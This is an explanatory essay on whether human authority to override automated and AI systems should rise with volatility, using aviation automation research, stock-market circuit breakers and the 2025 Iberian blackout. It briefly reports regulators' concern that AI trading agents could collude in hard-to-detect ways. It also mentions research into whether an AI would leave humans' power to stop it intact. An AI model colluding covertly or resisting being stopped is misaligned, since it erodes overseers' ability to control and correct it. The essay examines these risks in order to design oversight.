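# Should Human Override Authority over AI Scale with Environmental Volatility?

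## What the proposal says and what it depends on

Override authority is the power of a person to stop, reverse or replace what an automated system does. Anyone who builds or regulates such a system has to decide how much override authority people should have, and whether that amount should change with conditions. One proposal is to give people more control when conditions are turbulent or have changed in kind, and less when conditions are stable. The problem is older than modern AI, and most of the concepts for discussing it come from aircraft cockpits and the control rooms of industrial plants.

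Suppose a program runs the gates of a dam. Its builders fitted it to ten years of ordinary rainfall, and in those years it has kept the water level steadier than the operators used to. Then a storm arrives that is larger than any in the data. The program keeps issuing commands, but the operator on duty can't tell from the commands alone whether they still make sense. Someone has to decide, preferably before the storm, whether the program keeps control of the gates or the operator takes over.

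### Three rules

The scaling rule gives the human operator more authority over an AI as conditions become more volatile. The rationale is that a program works from regularities in its data or its designers' plans, while a person can also use other knowledge, such as a phone call from upstream during a flood or a general grasp of how rivers behave. *Flight to the Future* (1997), the National Research Council's study of human factors in air traffic control, gives the classic version of this argument. People are thought to adapt better than automation to changing or unpredictable circumstances, and no designer can foresee everything that may happen in a complex environment. The human advantage is an assumption that each field has to check. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, warns in its guidance that automation may suddenly stop working in conditions its designer did not envisage,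 and that recovery may then depend on a rapid human response. People can therefore end up in charge even if no one planned it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own.

The scaling rule also has people make fewer decisions in calm conditions, on the grounds that they pay less attention when asked to decide too often. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, warns that human review gets worse when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving an agent's steps stop paying close attention to what they approve.

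Under the fixed rule, human authority is the same in flood and drought. Its best-known form is the principle of human-centred automation, which gives the person final authority at all times. One argument for it, given in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), is that a computer with the power to reassign control can itself fail, so operators would have to watch it on top of their other work. A fixed arrangement also makes it easier to know who is in charge. In 1994 at Nagoya, Japan, an Airbus pilot accidentally set the autopilot to break off the landing, then tried to land without properly cancelling that mode. Pilot and autopilot worked against each other with growing force, and the aircraft crashed. Frequent changes of control can disrupt performance even without such confusion. Inagaki cites an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which a tracking task switched between manual and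 automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and people performed worse when the cycles were very short.

The inverse rule gives the machine more authority when conditions are volatile, because events can move too fast for people to respond. Inagaki gives the example of an engine alert that comes on while an airliner is accelerating for takeoff. The pilot should abort if the aircraft is below a critical speed called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and start to close the throttles. The alert may be false, and a blown tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

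Inagaki compared the expected losses and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make this decision. The pilot should make it when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should make it very near V1 if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the situation. A clearer display, with "Go" or "Abort" in place of "Engine failure", would help, but in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, better displays alone did not match the accuracy achieved by shifting authority.

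Much of the engineering work on shifting control also tends to do the reverse of the scaling rule, giving people more to do in quiet periods and less in busy ones. Research on "adaptive automation", in which tasks move between person and machine during operation, began with a US Air Force project in 1974. One common design hands a task to the machine when a critical event occurs, on the assumption that the event will overload the operator. Another measures the operator's workload and hands tasks back when that workload falls too low.

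Operators do not reliably follow that pattern. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control, quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. The National Research Council also found little experimental evidence that people turn to automation more as a task gets harder. These habits do not prove that the scaling rule works, but a designer who chooses the inverse rule should expect people to try to take control.

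### Volatility, regime shift and time pressure

The arguments for the scaling rule and the inverse rule conflict less than they seem to, because "turbulence" covers several conditions. Volatility is how widely conditions vary over a short period while their underlying pattern stays the same. A regime shift is a lasting change in that pattern, after which past data no longer describe the present. Time pressure means there is too little time between the first sign of trouble and the harm.

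A bakery can face each of these without the others. Its Saturday sales may be double its Tuesday sales and also vary with the weather, in much the same way every year. An ordering program with a few years of records can handle this volatility. If the office block across the street closes for good, sales settle at a lower level and may even vary less than before, but the old records are no longer a good guide because there has been a regime shift. The oven can also catch fire on a normal morning when nothing in the street has changed.

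The argument from human knowledge applies to the closed office block, and the argument from speed applies to the oven. Volatility alone gives little support to either, since the program has already seen such swings and a person has no obvious advantage in predicting them. A rule that tracked only volatility would give the owner control of the Saturday orders but leave the program in control after the offices closed. Wide swings may still be useful evidence of a regime shift, but their value depends on how often a shift has actually occurred when they appear.

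### The right to stop and the share of decisions

"More human control" can also mean two things. One is the right to stop, which is a person's standing power to halt a system at any time. The other is the share of routine decisions that people make instead of the machine. The dam's operator may have an emergency switch all year but set the gates by hand on only three days. A rule can scale people's share of decisions without changing their right to stop the system.

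*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) separates the size of a delegated task from the authority that goes with it. A manager can tell an assistant "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" or dictate every booking, and in either case can ask to approve the plan first, keep only the power to step in, or give up that power. In aircraft, how much routine flying the automation does is likewise separate from whether the crew can overrule it. According to the National Research Council, Airbus A320 crews could override flight envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within set limits, only by turning off certain flight control computers. The equivalent systems on the MD-11 and the Boeing 777 had soft limits that the crew could override.

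Proposals for AI agents often concern the share of actions that need human approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. This resembles the part of the scaling rule that reduces human authority in calm conditions, but it relies on the agent's track record instead of a measure of volatility. That is a weakness when conditions change, because reliability under the old conditions is little evidence of reliability under the new ones. A further problem is whether an AI would have reason to leave humans' right to stop it intact, which researchers study with a formal model called the off-switch game.

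Engineers have a finer scale for these arrangements. Sheridan and Verplank introduced it in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and later writers use a list of ten "levels of automation":

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2–4 | The computer lists options, narrows them down, or suggests one |
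| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7–9 | The computer acts, then informs the person always, on request, or when it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person |

Inagaki places the limit of human final authority between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the machine acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it in time. The difference matters in a crisis, when a busy person is most likely to miss the deadline. Some combat aircraft use level 6 for this reason. A computer warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot does not respond, it takes control to avoid the ground.

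In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by applying it separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a single system can have a different level for each function. Inagaki recounts that a National Research Council committee, discussing future air traffic control, favoured high automation for gathering and analysing information but wanted human controllers to make most of the decisions. For the dam, a scaling rule could likewise give the operator the choice of gate setting in a storm and leave the gauges, flood forecast and motors automatic.

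### Handover latency and the ironies of automation

The authority to override an AI is of little use if a person cannot exercise it in time. Miller points out that having this power does not guarantee that an intervention will be timely or that it will not destabilise the system. Handover latency is the time from the first sign of trouble to an effective human action, and it has five parts. At the dam, a gauge has to detect the rising water, an alarm has to alert the operator, and the operator has to understand what is happening, decide what to do, and act. The gates then need time to move.

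Designers can shorten some of these parts, and sometimes they lengthen one on purpose. On some airliners, the fire bell stays silent during takeoff until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until some seconds after V1, so that it does not distract the crew. The time a person needs to understand the situation is harder to shorten. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called to an automated plant by an alarm has not had that time, and has to act on minimal information or spend time looking.

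Bainbridge argues more broadly that automation makes this moment worse. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including the emergencies. But manual skill fades without use, and so does the ability to recall how a process behaves. When the machine fails, the person who takes over is therefore out of practice in a situation that needs more skill than usual. The operator cannot make up for this by watching closely in the meantime, because people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The most successful automated systems rarely need intervention, so they may need the most spending on operator training.

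The scaling rule has this problem because it gives people few decisions in calm conditions, which removes the practice they would need in volatile ones. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical, though she pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. A scaling rule that included regular practice would require more human work in calm periods than efficiency alone would justify.

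In 1997 the National Research Council knew of pilots and controllers who reported fading skills, but it knew of no objective evidence that long use of automation made their manual performance worse. Researchers have since measured the effect in pilots. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute by a former US accident investigator that reuses Bainbridge's title, concluded that the problems were still unresolved despite decades of research. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, and think that prolonged use wears down the judgement that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own reports, so it gives better grounds for expecting the effect than for estimating its size.

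### When a handover pays

A handover is worth making when the person's contribution exceeds the combined harm from delay and the person's errors. Suppose that in the storm an operator who acted at once and made no mistakes would prevent 60 units of damage that the program would allow. If the handover takes ten minutes, each minute of delay causes 3 units of damage, and the operator's likely errors cause 20, the total harm is 50 and the handover is worth making. If the river rises faster and each minute causes 6 units, the total is 80 and the program should keep control of the gates, even though the operator still has just as much information that the program lacks. Turbulence can raise all three quantities, so the scaling rule is right only where the person's contribution grows faster than the harm from delay and errors.

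Four questions then apply to any particular system. One is whether the person has relevant information that the machine lacks. If the operator and the program get the same gauge readings, the operator's general good sense is a weak reason to answer yes. A call from someone standing upstream is a better reason.

The proposal also depends on whether the person has time to use that knowledge. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

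The proposal also depends on whether the system has a safe holding state, in which it can wait without the harm increasing. A stock exchange has one because it can pause trading, but an aircraft in flight and a dam with a flood coming in do not. Bainbridge advised making shutdown automatic where it is simple and cheap. The machine then acts quickly and the person has time to think, so the inverse rule can apply in the first seconds and the scaling rule afterward.

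The proposal also depends on what triggers the shift in authority and how reliable that trigger is. When hazards are rare, even an accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms. The National Research Council considered a system that catches 99.9% of hazards and gives a false alarm on about 6% of harmless occasions. If one occasion in a thousand is hazardous, only about one alarm in sixty is real, and people respond more slowly to alarms that are usually false. A trigger can also come too late. Bainbridge described how an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so that the readings look normal until the process is beyond control.

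## Trading halts on stock exchanges

A stock exchange can halt trading for five seconds, fifteen minutes or the rest of the day. Traders call such a halt a circuit breaker. It prevents panic selling while it lasts, but it also keeps investors who need cash from selling. Because exchanges can pause trading safely, they are a favourable setting for scaling human override authority with volatility. They also have a long record of using halts, since US exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988.

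### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. Staff of the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, and the SEC, which regulates US share markets, reconstructed the event in findings released that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects these findings, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account, quotes them at length.

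The day was turbulent before the crash began. Investors feared that a European government would default, and by 2:30 pm the Dow was down about 2.5%. The most important contract in the crash was the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index traded on the Chicago exchange CME. Standing orders to buy it had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund manager started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, through an algorithm. The algorithm kept its orders at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or the speed of the sale. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, were among the first buyers. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000 in total. The price fell about 3%.

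All this trading raised the volume, and the fund's algorithm sold faster as volume rose. Much of that volume came from programs passing the same contracts back and forth, so it didn't mean there were plenty of buyers, as high volume often does. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, the programs traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing orders to buy shrank to $58 million. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5% in four and a half minutes.

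At that moment CME's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets, IFM (2011), describes this as a "reserve" state, in which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but no trade could go through. When trading resumed, the selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. The E-mini began to recover, followed by the main fund that tracks the same index. The algorithm kept selling until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, less than half of its total, so it sold the rest after futures prices had begun to recover.

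### What people could do in five seconds

Five seconds is longer than Inagaki's pilot has to abort a takeoff, but the pilot chooses between two prepared actions. A futures trader ready to cancel could have withdrawn orders during the pause, but no trader could have found out why the price was falling. The questions traders tried to answer that afternoon when their own systems stopped take minutes or longer. The regulators' staff listed them: whether the prices were data errors, how the moves affected their risk limits and profits, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether their computers could cope with the volume.

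Programs, however, could recalculate and send new orders within the pause, and they probably supplied much of the early buying. A halt of this kind first stops the programs from trading, which doesn't require anyone to understand or decide anything. It then gives people authority only if the pause lasts long enough for them to use it.

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting traders supply the orders that led to the rally. But the exchange was assessing its own safeguard, and the pause came at the day's low for the contract, so this one episode isn't enough to tell whether the pause caused the recovery or the recovery was about to start anyway. The explanation is still plausible, because each sale had been setting off the next and the pause interrupted the chain. The regulators' staff also took the episode as evidence that a pause can help.

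People trading ordinary shares had more time, but the result was less encouraging. Some firms' trading systems shut themselves down when prices moved too far and left traders to decide whether to resume. This is the scaling rule applied within a firm. Some of these traders feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices, others cut back, and others stopped bidding. Those that switched to trading by hand could handle only a few securities, while volume rose nearly tenfold. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because dealers had entered those prices to meet their duty to quote and never expected anyone to trade at them.

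Each of these firms was being prudent. Stopping is a safe holding state for one firm, but it endangers the market when many firms stop at once while others still have to sell. The regulators' staff made the same point about firms' own trading pauses. A halt by the exchange avoids this problem because it stops buyers and sellers together.

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their 2:40 level. Human override authority also includes this power to reverse trades, which requires far less speed than the power to halt them. But traders had not known which trades would be cancelled, and some feared that a cancellation would leave them with only one side of a deal. This uncertainty was one factor in their decisions about whether to keep trading. In September the regulators and exchanges introduced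 a clearer and more objective process for cancelling trades.

The best time for human judgement was probably before the order went out at 2:32, when the signs of turbulence were already public. Within the previous year, the same fund manager had made an E-mini sale of similar size over five hours, partly by hand. The later sale took about 20 minutes, but it came on a day that was already bad for the markets, so the comparison doesn't prove that a person would have prevented the crash. It does suggest a workable form of the scaling rule, in which a firm requires a person to approve large orders before they start on turbulent days, and to set their pace.

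### Knight Capital and Citigroup

Market turbulence would have been the wrong trigger for human override at Knight Capital, a US broker-dealer, on 1 August 2012, because the SEC (2013) traced the failure to the firm's own software. In 2005 Knight had moved a piece of code in the program that sent out its orders, which broke an old function that the firm no longer meant to use but left in place. In late July 2012 it installed new code in the same program incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, certain customer orders set off the broken function, and the program could no longer detect when an order was complete.

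In 45 minutes the program sent more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded over 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to the program and identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, so the case is weak evidence of how people respond to a proper alarm. The SEC also found that the firm lacked adequate written procedures for such an incident, so anyone who noticed the problem would have had to work out a response while the losses grew.

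Above all, Knight lacked an automatic cut-off. The account that collected the unwanted shares was not linked to the firm's automated controls on its total exposure, and the firm had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Either safeguard, if working, could have stopped the program long before anyone diagnosed the fault.

In May 2022, Citigroup's automatic controls stopped most of a mistaken order, but a trader let the rest through. The trader, at the firm's London business, meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the figure into the wrong field, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, one of the two UK regulators that fined the firm, distinguishes "hard" blocks, which a trader cannot override, from "soft" blocks, which a trader can. The order produced 711 warnings, 65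 of them hard blocks, in a pop-up window that displayed only 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without noticing the mistake.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next. The warning appeared at 08:56 on 2 May. Hard blocks removed $248 billion from the basket, and the trader clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed the remaining total of about $196 billion. Further controls removed another $7 billion. An algorithm then began to sell the rest in small slices scheduled through the end of the day, while other controls suspended 242 of the orders, worth $163 billion.

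The team that usually monitored such orders had handed the work to another desk because of staff leave, and that desk did not escalate the 284 alerts it received. A second team's system had filtered out most of its alerts. That team emailed about the problem at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had found the error and cancelled the rest of the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

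The trader had authority at every step but at first approved the order without careful review, much as users with approval fatigue do with AI agents' requests. A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire order, and Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013. The algorithm's slow pace also helped, because in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received, and the trader could still cancel the rest.

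The FCA also criticised Citigroup over the level at which its system suspended live orders. The firm raised that level when volatility rose at the start of the pandemic, then failed to review whether the new level was effective. In effect, Citigroup had followed the inverse rule by giving its system more freedom in volatile markets, and the higher level was still in place two years later. Any rule that changes authority with conditions, including the scaling rule, needs a reliable way to change it back.

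### Price bands and market-wide halts

After the flash crash, regulators and exchanges added automatic stops for individual shares. The first version, from June 2010, halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had changed by 10% over the preceding five. The Limit Up/Limit Down Plan later replaced it with price bands. For most large companies, during most of the day, the bands lie 5% above and below the average price over the last five minutes. Shares can trade only within the bands. If the price stays at a band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The bands therefore block only trades at extreme prices during a brief disturbance, and trading pauses if the disturbance persists.

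These bands move with the price, so they do not limit how far a share can fall over a whole day. Market-wide halts depend instead on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The first two levels apply only before 3:25 pm, and each can halt trading only once a day.

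A program checks the index every second against thresholds that people chose in advance, and no official decides on the day whether a halt is wise. During the 15-minute halt, traders can reconsider and prepare orders, and auctions then set the prices at which shares reopen. People have a real share of the decisions at this stage, but they cannot keep the market open when the index reaches the threshold.

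Exchanges have repeatedly had to correct the thresholds for halting trading. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and advisers from trading firms, describes the changes. After the Dow lost 22.6% in one day in the crash of October 1987, the exchanges set halts at falls of 250 and 400 points, or about 12% and 19% at the time. They later raised these to 350 and 550 points, but share prices had risen so much that on 27 October 1997 a fall of only 4.54% triggered the first halt. The Dow fell again after trading resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day at a loss of about 7%. SEC staff found little evidence of a shortage of buyers that would have justified stopping trading.

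In 1998 the exchanges set the thresholds for market-wide halts at falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow. The flash crash of 2010 did not trigger a halt because the Dow fell only about 9%. The present thresholds date from 2012.

### The four halts of March 2020

The market first reached the 7% threshold when the pandemic arrived in the United States, and did so four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
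|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Before the first three halts, index futures had fallen to their overnight limit of 5%, so sellers were waiting when the market opened at 9:30. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the open, before most of its shares had completed their opening auctions.

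These days also showed how long a handover takes under nearly ideal conditions. Each time, staff of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened a conference call with the other exchanges before the index had fallen 7%, so everyone on the call expected the announcement. Automatic messages stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, but CME did not receive them, and its staff halted the related futures by hand when they heard the news. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the gap. The delay was about twelve times as long as the entire pause of 2010, even though the staff were waiting for a signal and had one agreed action to take.

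The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that second-to-second movement in quoted prices was unusually large on the halt days but subsided quickly after the reopening auctions. For shares, it settled near the level of other turbulent days that spring, and for exchange-traded funds, mostly near the January level. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions on the first three days together handled about as much volume as ordinary opening auctions in January.

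That evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The exchanges were assessing their own rules, and prices often move less after the opening rush anyway. Isolating the effect of the halts would require a comparison with similar days on which trading continued. The closest example is 11 March, when the index fell as much as 6.07% and recovered without a halt, but one day is too few for a useful comparison.

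Reopening was also uneven. Many shares hit their price bands and paused again, especially on 16 March, when few had traded before the halt. More hit the upper band than the lower one, so part of this was a rebound. Funds paused less often on exchanges that automatically extended a reopening auction when its price would have fallen outside a set range. Fewer shares than usual were available at the best prices early on the halt days. The Working Group's six measures didn't include the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, so its data cannot show whether trading cost more after the halts.

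Traders seem to have improved with practice. During the first halt, some were unsure about the exchanges' different rules for entering and cancelling orders, but this became less of a problem with experience. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, though it may also have helped that they had been trading all morning and had fallen gradually. The Working Group recommended that designated firms take part in at least one test halt a year. Bainbridge's advice on regular practice applies to markets too.

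### Rushing to sell before the threshold

A predictable halt may encourage the selling it is meant to contain. If traders expect a halt when the market falls 7%, those who want to sell have a reason to do so at 6%. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited evidence of this "magnet effect" from China, where selling intensified as prices approached a 7% threshold. The subcommittee recommended that the United States return to a first threshold of about 10%.

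The Working Group rejected that advice based on evidence from March 2020. On 11 March the index fell more than 6% but rebounded before reaching 7%. On the four days when trading was halted, the index kept falling after trading resumed, and its lows did not cluster around 7% or 13%. The one member who had also served on the 2016 subcommittee accepted this conclusion.

Four halts are a small sample for rejecting the magnet effect. A rush to sell would appear in the last minutes before the threshold, and on three of the four days trading halted within six minutes of the opening. The level where prices settled afterwards is weak evidence of how quickly they fell 7%.

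The length of the expected closure may matter more than the threshold. The Chinese traders were trying to sell before the market closed, whereas the first two US halts are set to last only 15 minutes. The events of 1997 fit this explanation, because many observers thought the prospect of a second halt, which would close the market for the day, had added to the selling after the first. If so, a pause is a safe holding state only while people believe they can trade again soon. The US market has never come near the 20% threshold, at which people would stop believing this.

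### When the trading floor closed

The halts provide little evidence about whether people add anything when they have time to act. The NYSE's trading floor provides better evidence. It still had human brokers and market makers working alongside computers when the pandemic began. The brokers handled clients' orders, and the market makers had a duty to keep trading in particular shares orderly. The NYSE closed the floor on 23 March 2020, five days after the last of the four halts, and trading continued electronically.

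Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch used the closure as a natural experiment in *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (2025). Comparing trading before and after the closure would have mixed its effects with those of the pandemic, so they compared the change in NYSE-listed shares with the change in similar shares that were not traded on a floor. This is called a difference-in-differences design. Suppose an index of pricing errors rose from 100 to 154 for the NYSE shares and from 100 to 150 for the others. The estimated effect of the closure would be the extra 4 points. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the closure, which is a strong assumption in a pandemic that hurt some industries much more than others.

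They found that without the floor traders, trading cost more and pricing errors, meaning short-lived departures of a share's price from its underlying value, were larger. They attribute this to the useful information that people exchange when they meet in person, which algorithms lack. The scaling rule assumes that humans have this advantage.

Hu and Murphy reached a less favourable conclusion in *Vestigial Tails?*, a study of the auction that sets each day's closing price. They found that floor brokers make closing prices less efficient. Floor brokers could submit and change certain closing orders later than other traders, which left the others less time to respond. The two results are compatible if floor traders bring useful information during the day but this privilege harms pricing at the close. In that case, the special powers people have would matter more than whether they are present.

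Neither finding establishes that people were more useful in turbulent markets. The increase in pricing errors is an average over a period that was turbulent almost throughout, so it does not show whether people helped more on volatile days than on calm ones. The case for scaling human authority with volatility depends on that difference, because a benefit that was the same every day would support a fixed human role on the floor.

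### The Bank of England on AI agents

The algorithm behind the flash crash followed a simple instruction. AI agents could devise trading strategies as well as carry them out, which makes it harder to foresee what they will do and to decide how to stop them. Speaking at a conference in June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a person in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Her remark covered payments and shopping as well as trading. It was about the share of decisions that involve a person, and it leaves room for people to keep the right to stop an agent.

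Breeden also suggested research into whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers, or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose a design. A switch that depended on finding AI models at fault would act too late, since the regulators' staff needed almost five months to publish their findings on the flash crash. It would have to respond to prices, as existing halts do, and regulators would have to investigate the cause afterwards. A switch that stopped only the AI agents could also repeat the mass withdrawal of 2010, if those agents had been doing much of the buying.

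Few financial firms give AI agents broad autonomy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, among firms that answered the full version of an October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, about 80% used agents to support decisions that stayed under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system, warned in November that wider use could speed up movements of money and leave firms and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent worked as intended.

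Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee, had raised similar concerns in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), on how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. According to a Global Trading news report of the same title, he feared that AI trading agents could amplify shocks or collude in ways that are hard to detect, and he warned that heads of trading would have to answer for failures. His remedies included internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch.

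*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hall again warned of collusion and greater volatility, and also of a threat to the supply of willing buyers and sellers. A trading halt depends on that supply, because the market can reopen in good order only if enough traders return. In March 2020 the five most active firms generally accounted for a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening ones. If such firms relied on similar agents that all withdrew in response to the same event, a 15-minute pause might end with no more buyers than it began with. The Bank of England is studying this kind of herding with the Bank for International Settlements in Project Logos, which places AI agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers.

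## Power grids and nuclear plants

A power grid cannot pause for fifteen minutes as a stock exchange can. Generators must produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment, and a mismatch of a few seconds can shut down equipment that the rest of the grid depends on. People cannot react that fast, so engineers automated the fastest decisions and left the slower ones to control-room operators.

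### How a grid divides control by time

A grid's frequency is the number of times per second that its alternating current completes a cycle. The normal value is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe, and it falls when demand exceeds supply. Several kinds of control protect this balance and the equipment:

| Control | Usual time | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Fractions of a second to seconds | A device disconnects a line, transformer or generator |
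| Primary frequency response | Seconds | Generators adjust their own output |
| Automatic load shedding | Seconds | Relays disconnect groups of customers at a set frequency |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | A central computer changes the output of selected plants |
| Operator action | Minutes to hours | People start plants, redirect power or order customers disconnected |

Load shedding, or disconnecting customers, appears twice because either relays or people can do it. Operators usually shed load when the frequency falls slowly, and relays do so when it falls fast, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards. Load shedding is the closest thing a grid has to a safe holding state. It protects the equipment and the remaining customers, but it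 can endanger the people who lose power.

This division depends on speed and hardly at all on volatility. A relay acts before anyone can veto it, on a quiet night as well as in a storm. People can therefore exercise authority over the fastest decisions only by choosing the relay's settings in advance.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

On 28 April 2025, a mild and mostly sunny day, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than a minute and a half. It was the first blackout on the European grid caused by excess voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains the mechanism for non-specialists. In alternating current circuits, some energy flows back and forth without doing useful work, and engineers call this reactive power. Equipment can raise the voltage by producing reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power. Reactive power cannot travel far, so each area needs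 its own means of voltage control.

Wind and solar plants supplied about 70% of Spain's generation that day. They absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Twice in the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid. The operators reconnected ten transmission lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some reactors, which on a grid are coils that absorb reactive power.

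The swings died down, but these measures also raised the voltage, partly because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power. The operators had followed a protocol agreed between Spain and France. The voltage was still within its permitted range, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

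At 12:32 the voltage began to rise quickly. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) and so absorbed less reactive power. At 12:32:57 a relay switched off a transformer near Granada, which disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 MW within the next two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The last link to France failed at 12:33:24.

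By 12:32, operators had connected about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity. They had full authority over the rest but had to switch it on by hand. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the expert panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only fast automatic devices could have limited the voltage. In France, about half the shunt reactors can connect automatically.

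The automatic defences failed as well. When the frequency fell, relays disconnected customers as intended, but this load shedding was designed mainly for a shortage of generation. Here it raised the voltage further, because some of the disconnected equipment had been absorbing reactive power. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's report, quotes its conclusion that existing defence plans were "not sufficiently equipped" to stop a collapse of this kind.

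The scaling rule is meant for this kind of situation, and an engineer who understood the cascade would have had more information than the relays. But after 12:32, that knowledge could no longer change the outcome.

It could have helped earlier in the day. Bialek (2026) stresses in slides on the blackout that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found that a generator had become unavailable the night before and nobody had replaced it. Fewer plants were scheduled to control voltage than on any earlier day that year.

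Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, asked for help before the collapse. According to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025), Portugal's grid operator agreed to reduce the flow of power between the countries, but not before 12:45. The fastest thermal plant needed about 90 minutes to warm up and had started only minutes before the blackout.

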